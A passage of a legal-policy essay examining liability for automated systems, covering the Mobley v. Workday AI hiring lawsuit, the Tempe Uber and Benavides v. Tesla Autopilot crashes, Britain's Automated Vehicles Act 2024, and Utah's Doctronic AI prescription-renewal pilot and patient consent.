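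Many real cases will fall between the two. An employer that tells a system to prefer "recent graduates" has chosen a criterion that disadvantages older people, but the system still determines how much weight to give it and who counts as recent. Lin left such disputes until the parties would have evidence about how much of any disparity came from the employers' preferences and how much came from Workday's algorithms.

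### Why the employer stays liable

An employer that delegates hiring decisions to a vendor's software can still be sued for discrimination, even if the vendor can be sued too. The US Supreme Court wrote in 1978 that an employer cannot avoid its responsibilities by delegating discriminatory programmes to "corporate shells", and Lin applied the same principle to algorithms. In this respect the duty not to discriminate resembles the non-delegable duty to provide a safe workplace. An employer that buys a biased system and screens applicants with it has used a biased hiring practice, even if it did not understand the system. Mills (2026) reports in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* that a Connecticut law in force since 1 October 2026 bars employers from using AI as a defence to discrimination claims.

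Making the vendor liable as well as the employer covers intentional discrimination that the employer doesn't know about. At the hearing Lin gave Workday's lawyers a hypothetical in which a vendor knowingly sells a tool that screens out everyone who went to a historically Black college, and the employers who use it don't know. The lawyers conceded that an employer would have to know what was happening to be liable for intentional discrimination. Unless the vendor is covered too, nobody in this example would be liable for the deliberate discrimination, which Lin called "the very gap that the agency theory is intended to address."

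Vendors and employers can decide between themselves who bears the loss. Software contracts commonly make the customer responsible for using the product lawfully and cap what the vendor owes, often based on the fees paid. Some add an indemnity, a promise by one side to cover the other's losses. A large employer may be able to get one from the vendor, while a small employer usually has to take the standard terms. These terms don't bind the applicant, who never agreed to them. Chang (2026) points out in *Algorithm as Agent* that a vendor also can't avoid being treated as an agent by having the contract call it an independent contractor, because agency depends on the facts of the relationship and not on its label.

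Contracts also affect who can notice a problem. Workday's agreements with its customers forbid it to look at applicants' confidential personal data, except under court order, so it cannot freely see whom its scoring affects. The employer holds that data but cannot see how the scoring works. Workday says it rigorously tests its products for harm to protected groups, but neither company is well placed to check the results of a particular employer's hiring, which is a practical reason for making both answerable.

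### What the applicants knew

Mobley typically found a job advertised on a site such as LinkedIn and clicked through to a Workday page on the employer's website, where he created an account and uploaded his résumé. Some employers also required a test that, he says, carried Workday's brand. He could therefore tell that Workday was handling his application, but he had to infer from the speed and timing of the rejections that a program was judging it.

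Workday has argued that a notice inviting people to join the lawsuit would be unworkable because applicants cannot tell whether its software "denied" them a recommendation. People who cannot tell whether a system has scored them can hardly have consented to the score. Mobley testified that he sometimes left the dates of his education off his résumé because employers might use them to work out his age. An applicant can take that precaution against a recruiter, but it is much harder to guard against undisclosed criteria.

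Mobley's claims do not depend on what he agreed to. A clear notice about automated screening would have told him more, but it would not have reduced any disparity among the applicants who accepted it. Consent is more central to a separate California lawsuit against Eightfold AI. According to HR Dive, the plaintiffs allege that Eightfold used unverified outside sources to compile reports on applicants without their knowledge or consent, and ranked them by "likelihood of success".

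### The case against calling Workday an agent

Workday compares its recruiting software to Microsoft Word. Customers all buy the same product, decide which features to turn on and run it without Workday's help. They can read every application and ignore any score, and Workday denies that its AI decides whom to reject. But unlike Word, Workday's software can label a candidate a "low" match. Lin also noted that Workday's website had advertised software that could "reduce time to hire by automatically dispositioning or moving candidates forward", which is hard to reconcile with the claim that it only supplies a tool.

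Workday argued that the word "agent" in the statutes makes employers liable for their agents, not the agents themselves. It relied on *Miller v. Maxwell's International* (1993), in which the federal appeals court for the western states refused to hold individual supervisors liable. Lin found that the court's two reasons did not apply to Workday. The court had wanted to protect individuals with limited resources, but Workday is a large company. It had also assumed that an employer facing damages would quickly stop a supervisor from discriminating, but Workday's customers do not have that kind of power over its algorithms.

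The second ground is difficult because, under the Restatement, a legal agent works subject to the principal's control. An employer cannot inspect the rules a vendor's system uses to score people, let alone supervise the system as it runs. On this argument, the vendor is an independent contractor and falls outside the statutes. Chang replies that a person can be an agent even if the principal has no right to control their professional judgement. The employer also keeps the right to switch features off, audit the results, overrule individual decisions or end the contract, and these are forms of control even though it rarely uses them.

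This reply would also make a spreadsheet's maker an agent, since a company can switch off a spreadsheet, overrule it or cancel the subscription. Lin distinguished Workday from a spreadsheet by the function delegated to it. She treated the customers' weak control as a reason to hold Workday liable, whereas ordinary agency law would count it against finding an agency. Her 2024 order rests on the wording and purpose of the discrimination statutes and on earlier cases about delegation, and it does not cite the Restatement. That is a sound basis for a ruling about hiring, but it gives little support for treating an AI vendor as an agent where no statute extends liability to "any agent".

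The function test is also hard to limit. A recruiter who pastes fifty résumés into a general-purpose chatbot and asks for the best five has delegated the same function, but the chatbot's developer never agreed to screen applicants for anyone, and agency requires that agreement. Workday sells a product designed for recruiting, so it is fair to infer that it agreed to do some of the work. That inference is much weaker for the chatbot's developer. If a court dropped the requirement of agreement, it would turn nearly every supplier of AI models into an employer.

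### The age claims and the evidence

In May 2025 Lin provisionally allowed the age claim to proceed as a collective action, in which people with similar claims choose to join one lawsuit. The collective covers applicants aged 40 and over who applied through Workday since 24 September 2020 and were not recommended by its AI. Workday objected that 1.1 billion applications had been rejected on its software in that period. Lin replied that the estimate did not account for the limits in her definition of the collective, which excludes anyone the software screened only on an employer's own criteria. At this stage Mobley had to do little more than plausibly allege that the applicants had all faced the same system.

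In March 2026 Lin held that job applicants, not only employees, can bring disparate-impact claims under the federal age statute, although two appeals courts elsewhere had held the opposite. In June she let claims under California's discrimination law proceed. According to Maatman, Brown and Underwood's *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*, she held that an agent is directly liable under that law for its own part in hiring, so Workday's liability does not depend on that of its customers. Law360 reports that in July she refused to let Workday immediately appeal the ruling on the age statute.

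More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim, and the plaintiffs now also want to represent nationwide classes of applicants who allege race, sex, age and disability discrimination. On 10 November 2026 Workday opposed those classes and asked Lin to break up the age collective. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) describes the two filings, in which Workday calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". Workday argues that there is no evidence its AI ever scored most of the people who joined. The company adds that the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data contained no ages, and declined to give an opinion on causation.

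Workday also points out that the plaintiffs describe the same outcome, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had turned on a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not. This weakens the inference that Lin drew in 2024 from the number of Mobley's rejections, since people seem to be rejected many times even without Workday's AI. But it does not show that the features are harmless to older applicants, because most job applications end in rejection or silence anyway.

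Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027. No court has yet found that the software discriminated against anyone, and no appeals court has reviewed the ruling that Workday can be an agent. Bussing guesses in *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday* that the company is trying to narrow the dispute so that it can settle before the case makes law that would harm its business. A settlement might compensate some applicants, but other vendors would still not know whether the delegated-function test applies to them.

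## Driver and manufacturer in automated cars

In a partly automated car, the driver chooses the destination and the software steers and controls the speed, but the driver must watch the road and step in when the software makes a mistake. A recruiter using hiring software, by contrast, is free to ignore its scores but usually has no duty to check each one as it appears. If the driver fails to watch or step in and someone dies, a court may have to divide the blame between the driver and the manufacturer.

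### The death in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo that Uber had fitted with its own self-driving system. Rafaela Vasquez, the safety driver, sat behind the wheel to take over if the software failed. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, found that her phone had distracted her throughout the trip and that she looked up about a second before the impact.

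The NTSB's 2019 report also explains why the car did not stop by itself. Its sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object. With each change it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not predict her path. It detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before the impact but waited one second to respond, because Uber had programmed a delay to prevent needless hard braking. Uber had also disabled Volvo's own emergency braking while its system was driving. When Volvo simulated 20 variations of the crash with that braking switched on, the car avoided Herzberg in 17.

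Uber originally put two people in each test car but had cut this to one a few months before the crash. Its managers could review video of the safety drivers but rarely did. The NTSB named Vasquez's inattention as the probable cause. The contributing factors it listed included Uber's weak oversight of its drivers and failure to address automation complacency, the tendency to stop watching a machine that nearly always works.

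In March 2019 an Arizona county attorney, Sheila Polk, found no basis for charging Uber with a crime. A grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide the following year. In 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of supervised probation. Uber had settled with members of Herzberg's family within two weeks of the crash, for an undisclosed sum. As Vasquez's employer, it faced vicarious liability in a civil case. Criminal law has no general equivalent, so the prosecution focused on Vasquez, whose fault was easiest to see.

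The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this kind of outcome a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argued in a 2019 article that the human operator of an automated system can take the blame for its failure, which protects the technology and the company behind it. Her main examples were the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 and the loss of Air France flight 447 in 2009. In both, public accounts focused on the operators' errors, although the operators had limited control over the accident and the design of the systems had left them confused about what was happening.

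The Tempe case fits this description only in part. Vasquez had working brakes, and the NTSB thought an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the collision. But she had no say in the one-second delay, the disabled Volvo system or the decision to have her work alone. Those choices left her attention as the only protection for anyone crossing the road.

### *Benavides v. Tesla*

The owner of a private car is a customer of the manufacturer, not its employee, so an injured stranger cannot hold the manufacturer vicariously liable. The stranger has to show that the manufacturer was itself at fault or that the car was defective.

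On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot switched on. Autopilot keeps a car in its lane and controls its speed, but it is a "Level 2" system, so the driver must supervise it at all times. McGee dropped his phone and bent down to find it. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that the car passed a stop sign and a flashing red light at about 62 mph and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and badly injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, who had pulled over with her to look at the stars.

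McGee had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the cruise control, so he was choosing the car's speed himself. He was not looking at the road, and he admitted that he would not have crashed if he had paid attention.

Benavides's family and Angulo sued Tesla. They argued that the car lacked three features, which the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) lists in support of Tesla's appeal:

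- a geofence, meaning a restriction on where Autopilot would work, which would have disabled it on that road
- a camera to check that the driver was watching the road
- automatic braking for obstacles outside the car's lane

They also argued that Tesla had not warned drivers adequately. Judge Beth Bloom let the main claims go to a jury. Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* notes that the victims in earlier cases were the drivers. In the first trial over a fatal Autopilot crash, the driver had been drinking, and the jury cleared Tesla.

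Tesla (2025) answered each point in its motion to overturn the eventual verdict. It argued that of the more than 70 models offering driver assistance in 2019, only one, a Cadillac designed for hands-free driving, had a geofence, and only four used a camera to monitor the driver. It also argued that braking for objects outside the lane would have made cars stop for hazards that did not exist, and that no car on sale could have prevented this crash at that speed with the driver pressing the accelerator.

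Mary Cummings, a robotics professor who testified for the plaintiffs, said in a Bloomberg podcast that the car's computer had detected the end of the road and the parked vehicle but did not warn McGee or brake. Tesla said the detection came from a "shadow mode" that collected data for future features and was not connected to the brakes.

### Dividing $129 million

In August 2025 the jury held McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. It valued the harm at $129 million, with $59 million for Benavides's family and $70 million for Angulo. Tesla had to pay only its own share, $42.57 million. McGee's share was $86.43 million, but he had already settled with the plaintiffs separately. The jury also awarded $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone, bringing its total to $242.57 million. Tesla had earlier turned down a $60 million settlement offer, according to Fortune (2025).

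Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* points out that if McGee had sued, his 67% share of the fault would have prevented him from collecting anything under the rules in most states. Benavides and Angulo had done nothing wrong, so only McGee's share of the fault reduced what they could recover from Tesla.

Much of the continuing dispute is about the punitive damages. Florida limits them to three times the compensatory damages "awarded" to the plaintiffs. If that means the full $129 million, the limit is $387 million and the jury stayed well below it. Tesla argues that it means only the $42.57 million Tesla owes, which would make the limit $127.71 million. Under the first reading, it says, a company that was 1% responsible for a $300,000 injury would owe $3,000 in compensation but could face $900,000 in punitive damages. Tesla also argues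 that the US Constitution caps the punitive damages at the amount of the compensation, and that Florida law allows none at all in this case.

| Result on appeal | Compensation | Punitive damages | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judgment stands | $42.57m | $200m | $242.57m |
| Limit of three times Tesla's share | $42.57m | $127.71m | $170.28m |
| Limit equal to Tesla's share | $42.57m | $42.57m | $85.14m |
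| No punitive damages | $42.57m | none | $42.57m |
| Tesla not liable | none | none | none |

Tesla relies on *Tesla v. Banner* to argue against any punitive damages. Earlier in 2025, a Florida appeals court refused to allow punitive damages in that case, which concerned another Autopilot death. Florida requires clear and convincing evidence of recklessness comparable to manslaughter, and Tesla says the evidence in the two cases was essentially the same.

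In October 2025, after the verdict, Judge Bloom sanctioned Tesla for "willful" and "deliberate" violations, Electrek reports. Tesla had denied having data from the crash that an outside researcher later retrieved. Bloom had previously found no bad faith in Tesla's handling of the data. On 20 February 2026 she made public her decision to uphold the entire judgment. She wrote that the evidence "more than supports" the verdict and that Tesla had raised no new arguments, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026).

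Tesla's appeal is still pending in the federal Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit. In July 2026 the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked that court to reverse the judgment or at least apply the lower limit on punitive damages. A Florida bill to restrict manufacturers' liability for driving systems had failed in committee in March, though its sponsor can reintroduce it.

Tesla has continued to settle other cases. In September 2026 it settled on confidential terms with the family of Genesis Giovanni Mendoza Martinez, who died in California in 2023 when his Model S hit a fire truck about 12 minutes after he engaged Autopilot. The judge had found the name "Autopilot" "plausibly misleading" and cleared the case for trial, according to Carscoops' *Tesla Settles Potentially Costly Lawsuit Over Autopilot Death* (2026).

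### How well people supervise

Tesla's defence assumes that a driver who receives a warning and keeps both hands on the wheel can supervise the car. In *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018), Trent Victor and colleagues at Volvo tested something close to that assumption on a test track. Drivers supervised a highly reliable automated car for about 30 minutes. The car in front then changed lanes to reveal a stationary car or a large garbage bag, and the automation did not react. The drivers had received reminders to pay attention, and some had also been given explicit instructions about the system's limits. Even so, 21 of the 76 drivers (28%) crashed while looking straight at the obstacle.

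The reminders kept the drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel. The researchers concluded that the drivers who crashed had expected the car to deal with the obstacle. Neither a wheel sensor nor a camera can detect that expectation. The crashes show that watching the road is not enough, but 28% is a poor estimate of how often drivers would crash on a public road, because the test track may have made them feel safer.

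In 2024 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by insurers, published a study of ordinary driving in which 14 people each drove a Tesla Model 3 for a month. Together they covered more than 12,000 miles with Autopilot on, and the system issued 3,858 reminders to pay attention. Drivers usually responded within seconds by nudging the wheel, and they learned to do so before the warnings escalated. The institute cautioned that responding quickly to a reminder did not necessarily mean paying better attention to the road. With only 14 drivers, the study is weak evidence of how common this behaviour is.

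The US car-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), looked instead at what happened before crashes. In a 2024 investigation, it reviewed 956 reported crashes and identified 211 in which a Tesla using Autopilot hit something ahead that an attentive driver should have had time to respond to. In 59 of the 109 cases with enough data, the hazard would have been visible for at least five seconds. This is good evidence that many of these drivers were not supervising, but an investigation of crashes cannot show how often drivers stepped in successfully or whether Autopilot made driving safer overall. NHTSA blamed a mismatch between a "weak driver engagement system" and Autopilot's "permissive operating capabilities".

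### Whether the duty is fair

McGee could have left his phone on the floor. Drivers can easily avoid searching for a phone at 62 mph, and it is fair to hold them to that duty whatever their car can do. The same is true of Vasquez. But the Volvo drivers watched the obstacle until they hit it. They were doing roughly what a manual would ask, and it seems unfair to blame them in the same way for trusting a system that had worked without a fault for half an hour.

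A manufacturer that sells hundreds of thousands of cars knows that some drivers will stop watching the road, even if each of them could have avoided it. In its motion, Tesla cited evidence that its engineers had considered during development that drivers might "fail to pay attention" or use Autopilot on unsuitable roads. This is consistent with the jury's division of fault, which put most of the blame on McGee for looking away and a smaller share on Tesla for selling a system that handled his inattention so poorly.

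Tesla replies that carmakers are not insurers against reckless drivers, and that any safety feature, including a seat belt, may encourage a few people to take risks while protecting many more. It argues that if adding one feature makes a manufacturer liable for leaving out three others, the manufacturer's safest legal choice is to offer none. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce calls this an "innovation tax" and says it will cause deaths. Neither filing includes an estimate of how many safety features liability has kept off the market. The argument is also stronger against the $200 million in punitive damages than against the $42.57 million, which reflects harm that the jury attributed to Tesla.

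The manufacturers' argument about causation is stronger. A driver who presses the accelerator has taken over part of the driving, and no supervision system can do much to protect someone determined to override it. The NTSB reached a similar finding about a separate crash in Texas, where a Tesla hit a house and killed a 76-year-old woman. Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says* reports that the driver had pressed the accelerator all the way down.

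Tesla says that the car detected McGee's hands on the wheel continuously for the last 20 seconds, and offers this as proof that he was in control. However, he was looking for his phone during that time, which weakens Tesla's case on monitoring. He passed the sensor's test, but a camera might have detected that he was not looking at the road. Nobody can know whether an alarm would have made him look up, but the jury did not need certainty to find that it probably would have helped.

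### The Automated Vehicles Act

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 removes the duty to supervise from the person in the driving seat, but only if the vehicle qualifies as self-driving. To qualify, it must be able to travel safely and legally without a person monitoring it in order to intervene immediately. Autopilot as McGee used it would not qualify, because it depended on him to watch the road. The Department for Transport's *Statement of Safety Principles Call for Evidence* explains that the Act adopts many recommendations of the law commissions of England and Scotland.

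Each authorised vehicle must have an authorised self-driving entity, normally the manufacturer or the software developer. This company must be of good repute, have enough money to meet its obligations, and keep the vehicle driving safely and legally. If the vehicle breaks traffic rules, regulators can fine the company, order it to fix the problem, or suspend or withdraw the authorisation. The company commits a crime if it gives regulators false or incomplete safety information, and its senior managers can be personally liable. Prosecutors in Tempe had no comparable law written for the company that designed the driving system.

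The user-in-charge is the person who could take the controls while the vehicle drives itself. They cannot be prosecuted for offences that arise from how the vehicle drives, such as speeding or dangerous driving. They remain responsible for other duties, including insurance and seat belts, and must stay fit to drive. A licensed operator oversees the journey in vehicles that don't need a user-in-charge.

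When the system needs a human driver, it issues a transition demand, a signal to take control within a set period. The user-in-charge keeps the immunity during that period and generally loses it when the period ends, even if they have not taken control. The Act requires the period to be long enough for a person to prepare and take over, and it requires the vehicle to deal safely with someone who does not respond. The Act does not specify how many seconds the period must last. A United Nations regulation on automated lane-keeping systems generally requires a car to wait at least ten seconds after a transition demand before it starts to stop by itself.

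Research suggests that ten seconds is enough for most people to take over driving, but not for everyone. Zhang and colleagues (2019) combined 129 studies and found an average takeover time of about 2.7 seconds, though many of those experiments put people in urgent situations. Eriksson and Stanton (2017) asked 26 people in a simulator to take over at 70 mph without any emergency. Half of them took over within about 4.5 seconds when they had nothing else to do and about 6 seconds when they were reading, but the slowest needed more than 25 seconds. These are the times people needed to take the controls, and they may need longer to understand the traffic around them.

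A person who takes 15 seconds to respond to a ten-second demand would therefore be legally responsible for five seconds of driving before taking over. The vehicle is required to cope with an unanswered demand, which should prevent most accidents in that interval. If the vehicle fails to cope, prosecuting a slow user-in-charge could recreate the moral crumple zone at handover, so regulators need to make the period long enough for the slowest drivers who are fit to drive.

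An injured person would not have to wait for such a dispute to be settled. Under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, the insurer of a listed automated vehicle must compensate people injured while it is driving itself, and can then try to recover the money from the manufacturer or anyone else at fault. But as of June 2026, the government had not yet listed any vehicle (Allchorne, Folan and McCabe, 2026).

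The 2024 Act became law on 20 May 2024, but the authorisation scheme is not yet running. The Department for Transport consulted on the detailed regulations from December 2025 to March 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology policy. In June 2026 the department published ten draft safety principles for a consultation that closed on 9 September. The minister must give these principles particular regard when deciding whether a vehicle can travel safely by itself, according to the department's *Automated Vehicles*. The aim is for vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. The law firm CMS expects full implementation in the second half of 2027. Even then, drivers who use systems like Autopilot will still have to supervise them and will have no immunity under the Act.

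## Automated prescription renewal and the patient's consent

A patient whose blood-pressure tablets are running out wants the treatment to continue, and normally relies on a doctor to check that it should. In January 2026, Utah announced a pilot in which software does the checking. Doctronic built the system, runs the service and employs the doctors who review the software's decisions. Like a driver using Autopilot, those doctors are supposed to catch the software's mistakes, but they are due to review fewer of its decisions as the pilot goes on.

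### What Utah agreed to

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out the terms. Both sides signed it in October 2025, despite the word "draft" in its title. It ran for twelve months, and the state may extend it.

Patients upload an identity document and a selfie, photograph the pill bottle or an old label, and pay $4, according to Healthesystems' *Utah AI Prescription Renewal Pilot* (2026). The system checks the prescription against Surescripts, a network that holds pharmacies' dispensing records, and asks about side effects, allergies, other medicines and recent illness. It can then renew the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, but it cannot start a new drug or change a dose.

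The original list of 192 drugs included treatments for high blood pressure, diabetes and depression, and excluded controlled substances. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (May 2026) states that the list also excludes drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. That is hard to reconcile with the list including metformin, a diabetes drug for which, the same memorandum notes, recent kidney tests matter. The state has since removed two drugs, flecainide (for irregular heartbeat) and butalbital (for headaches).

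Doctors review the renewals of the first 250 patients before the pharmacy receives them. They review those of the next 1,000 patients afterwards, and then a monthly sample of 5–10%. The state later tightened the first phase. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, each group of medicines must now separately reach 250 filled prescriptions before it can move to the second phase. At any stage, the system must pass a case to a doctor if it finds conflicting information, a complicated history or signs of a drug-related problem. Patients and pharmacists can also ask for a doctor.

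Utah's licensing division promised not to enforce the ban on unlicensed practice against these renewals. It also promised not to discipline a doctor who relies on the system and serves only as the named prescriber. That second promise is inconsistent with the state's FAQ, which describes the licensing standards for the responsible professionals as "untouched". The agreement leaves an injured patient's right to sue intact.

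It requires Doctronic to have adequate financial resources but does not specify malpractice insurance. The FAQ now requires companies to carry malpractice cover that expressly includes AI, or to self-insure. Doctronic says it has a first-of-its-kind AI malpractice policy, according to Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026). Self-insurance would protect patients less, because a young company might not be able to pay a large claim.

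### The first five months

In May 2026 the state published results from a period when doctors still reviewed every case. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that the system recommended renewal in 72% of cases and referred the other 28% to a doctor. Reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information, such as laboratory results, for the rest. They considered 31% of the referrals overcautious.

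A second doctor then reviewed the renewals that the first had questioned. At least one of the two approved 97% of all recommended renewals, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. The second doctor did not recheck the renewals that the first had accepted, so this step could only raise the approval rate. The percentages work out to about 720 recommended renewals per 1,000 requests, of which the first doctor questioned 65 and neither doctor approved 22.

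The sample was small and the reviewers were Doctronic's own doctors. They judged each case on the information the system had collected, so they could easily miss anything it had failed to ask about. The results measure whether the doctors agreed with the software, not what happened to patients. About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page recorded no reports of serious safety incidents and no robust evidence of benefit. The state has since started an independent evaluation.

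### Consent to the goal and to the means

Informed consent is a patient's voluntary agreement to treatment after learning its nature, its important risks and the alternatives. Treatment without any consent can be battery, the tort of unwanted touching. If a patient consents without enough information, the claim is usually for negligence.

Someone renewing lisinopril, a common blood-pressure drug, agreed to take it when a doctor first prescribed it. Automated renewal changes who decides whether it is still suitable. Agency law might leave this decision to the agent, since implied authority covers reasonable means to the principal's goal. Medical law is stricter about substitutions. In *Perna v. Pirozzi* (1983), a patient had agreed to an operation by one surgeon, but two of the surgeon's colleagues performed it. New Jersey's Supreme Court held that this could be battery even if they operated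 competently, because the patient had not agreed to let them do it.

A renewal involves no touching, so a patient who objected to the machine would have to sue for negligence and show an injury. Under Utah's informed-consent statute, the patient must also prove that there was an undisclosed, substantial risk of serious harm and that a reasonable person who knew the facts would have refused. Many people with no other quick way to get their tablets would have accepted. Glenn Cohen, a Harvard law professor, concluded in a 2020 article that American law probably does not oblige doctors to disclose that AI helped them form a recommendation. That conclusion is easier to accept when a doctor makes the final decision than when no doctor sees the case until after the renewal has gone to the pharmacy.

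Utah requires Doctronic to identify itself before the system deals with a request, tell patients that they are dealing with generative AI, explain how it will use their data and tell them how to complain to the state. Patients must acknowledge these disclosures, and Doctronic's protocol also requires them to consent to taking part. They therefore know more than Derek Mobley did when he applied for jobs through Workday.

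Disclosing that the service uses AI is still not enough to give the patient a real choice about the means. A patient who reads this may assume that a doctor checks each answer, which is true in the first phase but not in the later ones. The patient would need to know which phase applies, how often doctors have disagreed with the system and what it cannot observe. For example, the system cannot measure the blood pressure of someone renewing lisinopril, whereas a pharmacist can (Drug Topics, 2026). The patient would also need to know the price and waiting time of the human alternative. Doctronic's proposal listed a video visit with a doctor at $39.

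A patient with two tablets left and a six-week wait for an appointment may understand all this and still feel they have no choice. Their consent would probably be valid, but it would not mean that they trusted the system. The May memorandum recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to share their medical records or take a free telehealth appointment, and record the reasons of those who decline both. This would give the system or a doctor more information without turning away people who have no regular doctor.

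### Whether consent moves the risk

Consent shifts some risk to the patient. A patient who knows lisinopril can cause a cough and develops one after a careful renewal ordinarily has no claim. But agreeing to the risks of a drug does not mean agreeing to careless prescribing. In *Tunkl v. Regents of the University of California* (1963), a hospital required a patient to give up the right to sue for negligence as a condition of admission. California's Supreme Court refused to enforce the release, partly because someone who needs treatment is in no position to bargain.

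In its terms of service, Doctronic stated that it "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice", denied any doctor–patient relationship and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. Renewals cost $4 each, so the limit would nearly always be $200. In its memorandum, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy proposed deleting the malpractice clause and exempting renewals under the pilot from the cap. The office now states in its FAQ that participating companies may not broadly disclaim liability for medical harm.

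Patients remain responsible for their own answers. If a patient conceals a symptom, a Utah court can reduce the damages by the patient's share of the fault, and award nothing if that share is half or more. A patient who never mentioned dizziness because the system asked a vague question would be much less at fault.

### The doctor who follows or overrides

A doctor must take the care that a reasonably competent doctor would take in the same circumstances, and using software does not lower that standard. A doctor who approves a renewal in the first phase is responsible for the decision, whatever the software recommended. In the later phases, every prescription still carries a doctor's name, but that doctor may never have seen the case. The more natural claim is then against Doctronic, for putting an unsafe system into service. Michelle Mello, a health-law professor at Stanford, told Marketplace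 that courts have not worked out whether the company bears the signing doctor's usual responsibility, mostly because no one has brought the question before them.

Suppose a 62-year-old woman asks for another 90 days of lisinopril. She feels well, but a recent blood test at another clinic showed high potassium, which lisinopril can make worse, and nobody has told her. The system recommends renewal, the reviewing doctor agrees, and a month later she develops a dangerous heart rhythm. The doctor is liable if a competent doctor would have wanted a recent blood test first. Otherwise, the patient probably has no claim against this doctor, just as she would have had none without the software.

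In another version the patient's potassium is normal and the system again recommends renewal, but the doctor refuses until she has a blood test. She cannot get an appointment for five weeks, runs out of tablets and has a stroke. Asking for the test may have been sensible, but leaving her without treatment probably was not, because the doctor could have authorised a 30-day supply and ordered the test. Her lawyer would certainly show the jury the system's recommendation, though it would not prove negligence.

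In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021), Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer gave each of 2,000 American adults one of four versions of a case in which a doctor chose a drug dose and the patient came to harm. An AI system had recommended either the standard dose or an unusual one, and the doctor either followed or rejected the advice. Participants judged the doctor more leniently for following advice to give standard care than for rejecting it. When the system recommended unusual care, rejecting its advice did not give the doctor similar protection.

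In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists*, Bernstein and colleagues (2025) asked 1,334 people whether a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed or a cancer had met the duty of care. The researchers varied what participants learned about the software and counted a "no" as siding with the patient.

| What participants learned | Sided with patient, brain bleed | Sided with patient, cancer |
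|---|---|---|
| No software involved | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| Software also missed it | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| Software found it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| Software found it, but half its alarms are false | 48.8% | 73.1% |

The radiologist looked considerably worse after overriding software that turned out to be right. Learning about the software's false alarms removed that effect in the brain-bleed case. The effect shrank less in the cancer case, and that drop could have been due to chance. These results give Utah a reason to publish detailed error rates, since jurors may otherwise assume the system is nearly always right.

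These radiologists had ignored a warning, whereas the doctor who withheld lisinopril was more cautious than the software, so a jury might be more forgiving of that doctor. Both experiments used short written cases without expert witnesses or deliberation. Even so, the results suggest that a doctor who worries about being sued has a reason to agree with the system when its advice is conventional. If reviewers agree for that reason, their approval becomes a weaker safeguard.

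### Access and the medical profession's objections

Doctronic argues that many patients have no easy alternative. All but five of Utah's counties have areas short of primary care doctors, and by one estimate 22.1% of the state's adults have no primary care provider. The company and the state both cite an estimate that links failure to take medication to about 125,000 American deaths a year. Faster renewals could prevent only some of these deaths. Matt Pavelle, Doctronic's co-founder, told Fierce Healthcare that about 30% of the problem comes from difficulty getting prescriptions, and he included people who cannot afford the drugs in that figure.

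A better argument for the pilot is that ordinary renewals are often cursory too. According to the state's memorandum, doctors covering for colleagues approve refills from a queue with little individual review, and Utah pharmacists can already give some emergency refills without a doctor's permission. But the state also concedes there that a pharmacist can talk to the patient in person, and that missing records matter most in long-term illness, which Doctronic's system mainly handles.

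The state's medical board learned of the agreement only after the system was live. In a letter of 20 April, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked for immediate suspension. It argued that every refill requires clinical judgement about doses, side effects and interactions, and that patients who keep renewing without an assessment may stay on outdated treatment for months or years. The state refused the next day because doctors were still reviewing every renewal (Utah Division of Professional Licensing, *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns*, 2026). That is a fair answer for the first phase, but the pilot is meant to move beyond that phase.

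In June the American College of Physicians (2026) urged the board to oppose any move to autonomous renewals without independent evidence of safety. It argued that agreement with reviewing doctors is not enough, and warned that clinicians may trust the software too much, as drivers do with reliable automated cars. Doctors have a financial interest in keeping this work, but that does not make the clinical objections wrong. Nor do all the critics reject the idea. Eric Bressman, a doctor at the University of Pennsylvania, and other experts would accept AI prescribing if the systems met standards comparable to those for human doctors, according to Perrone (2026), in *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*

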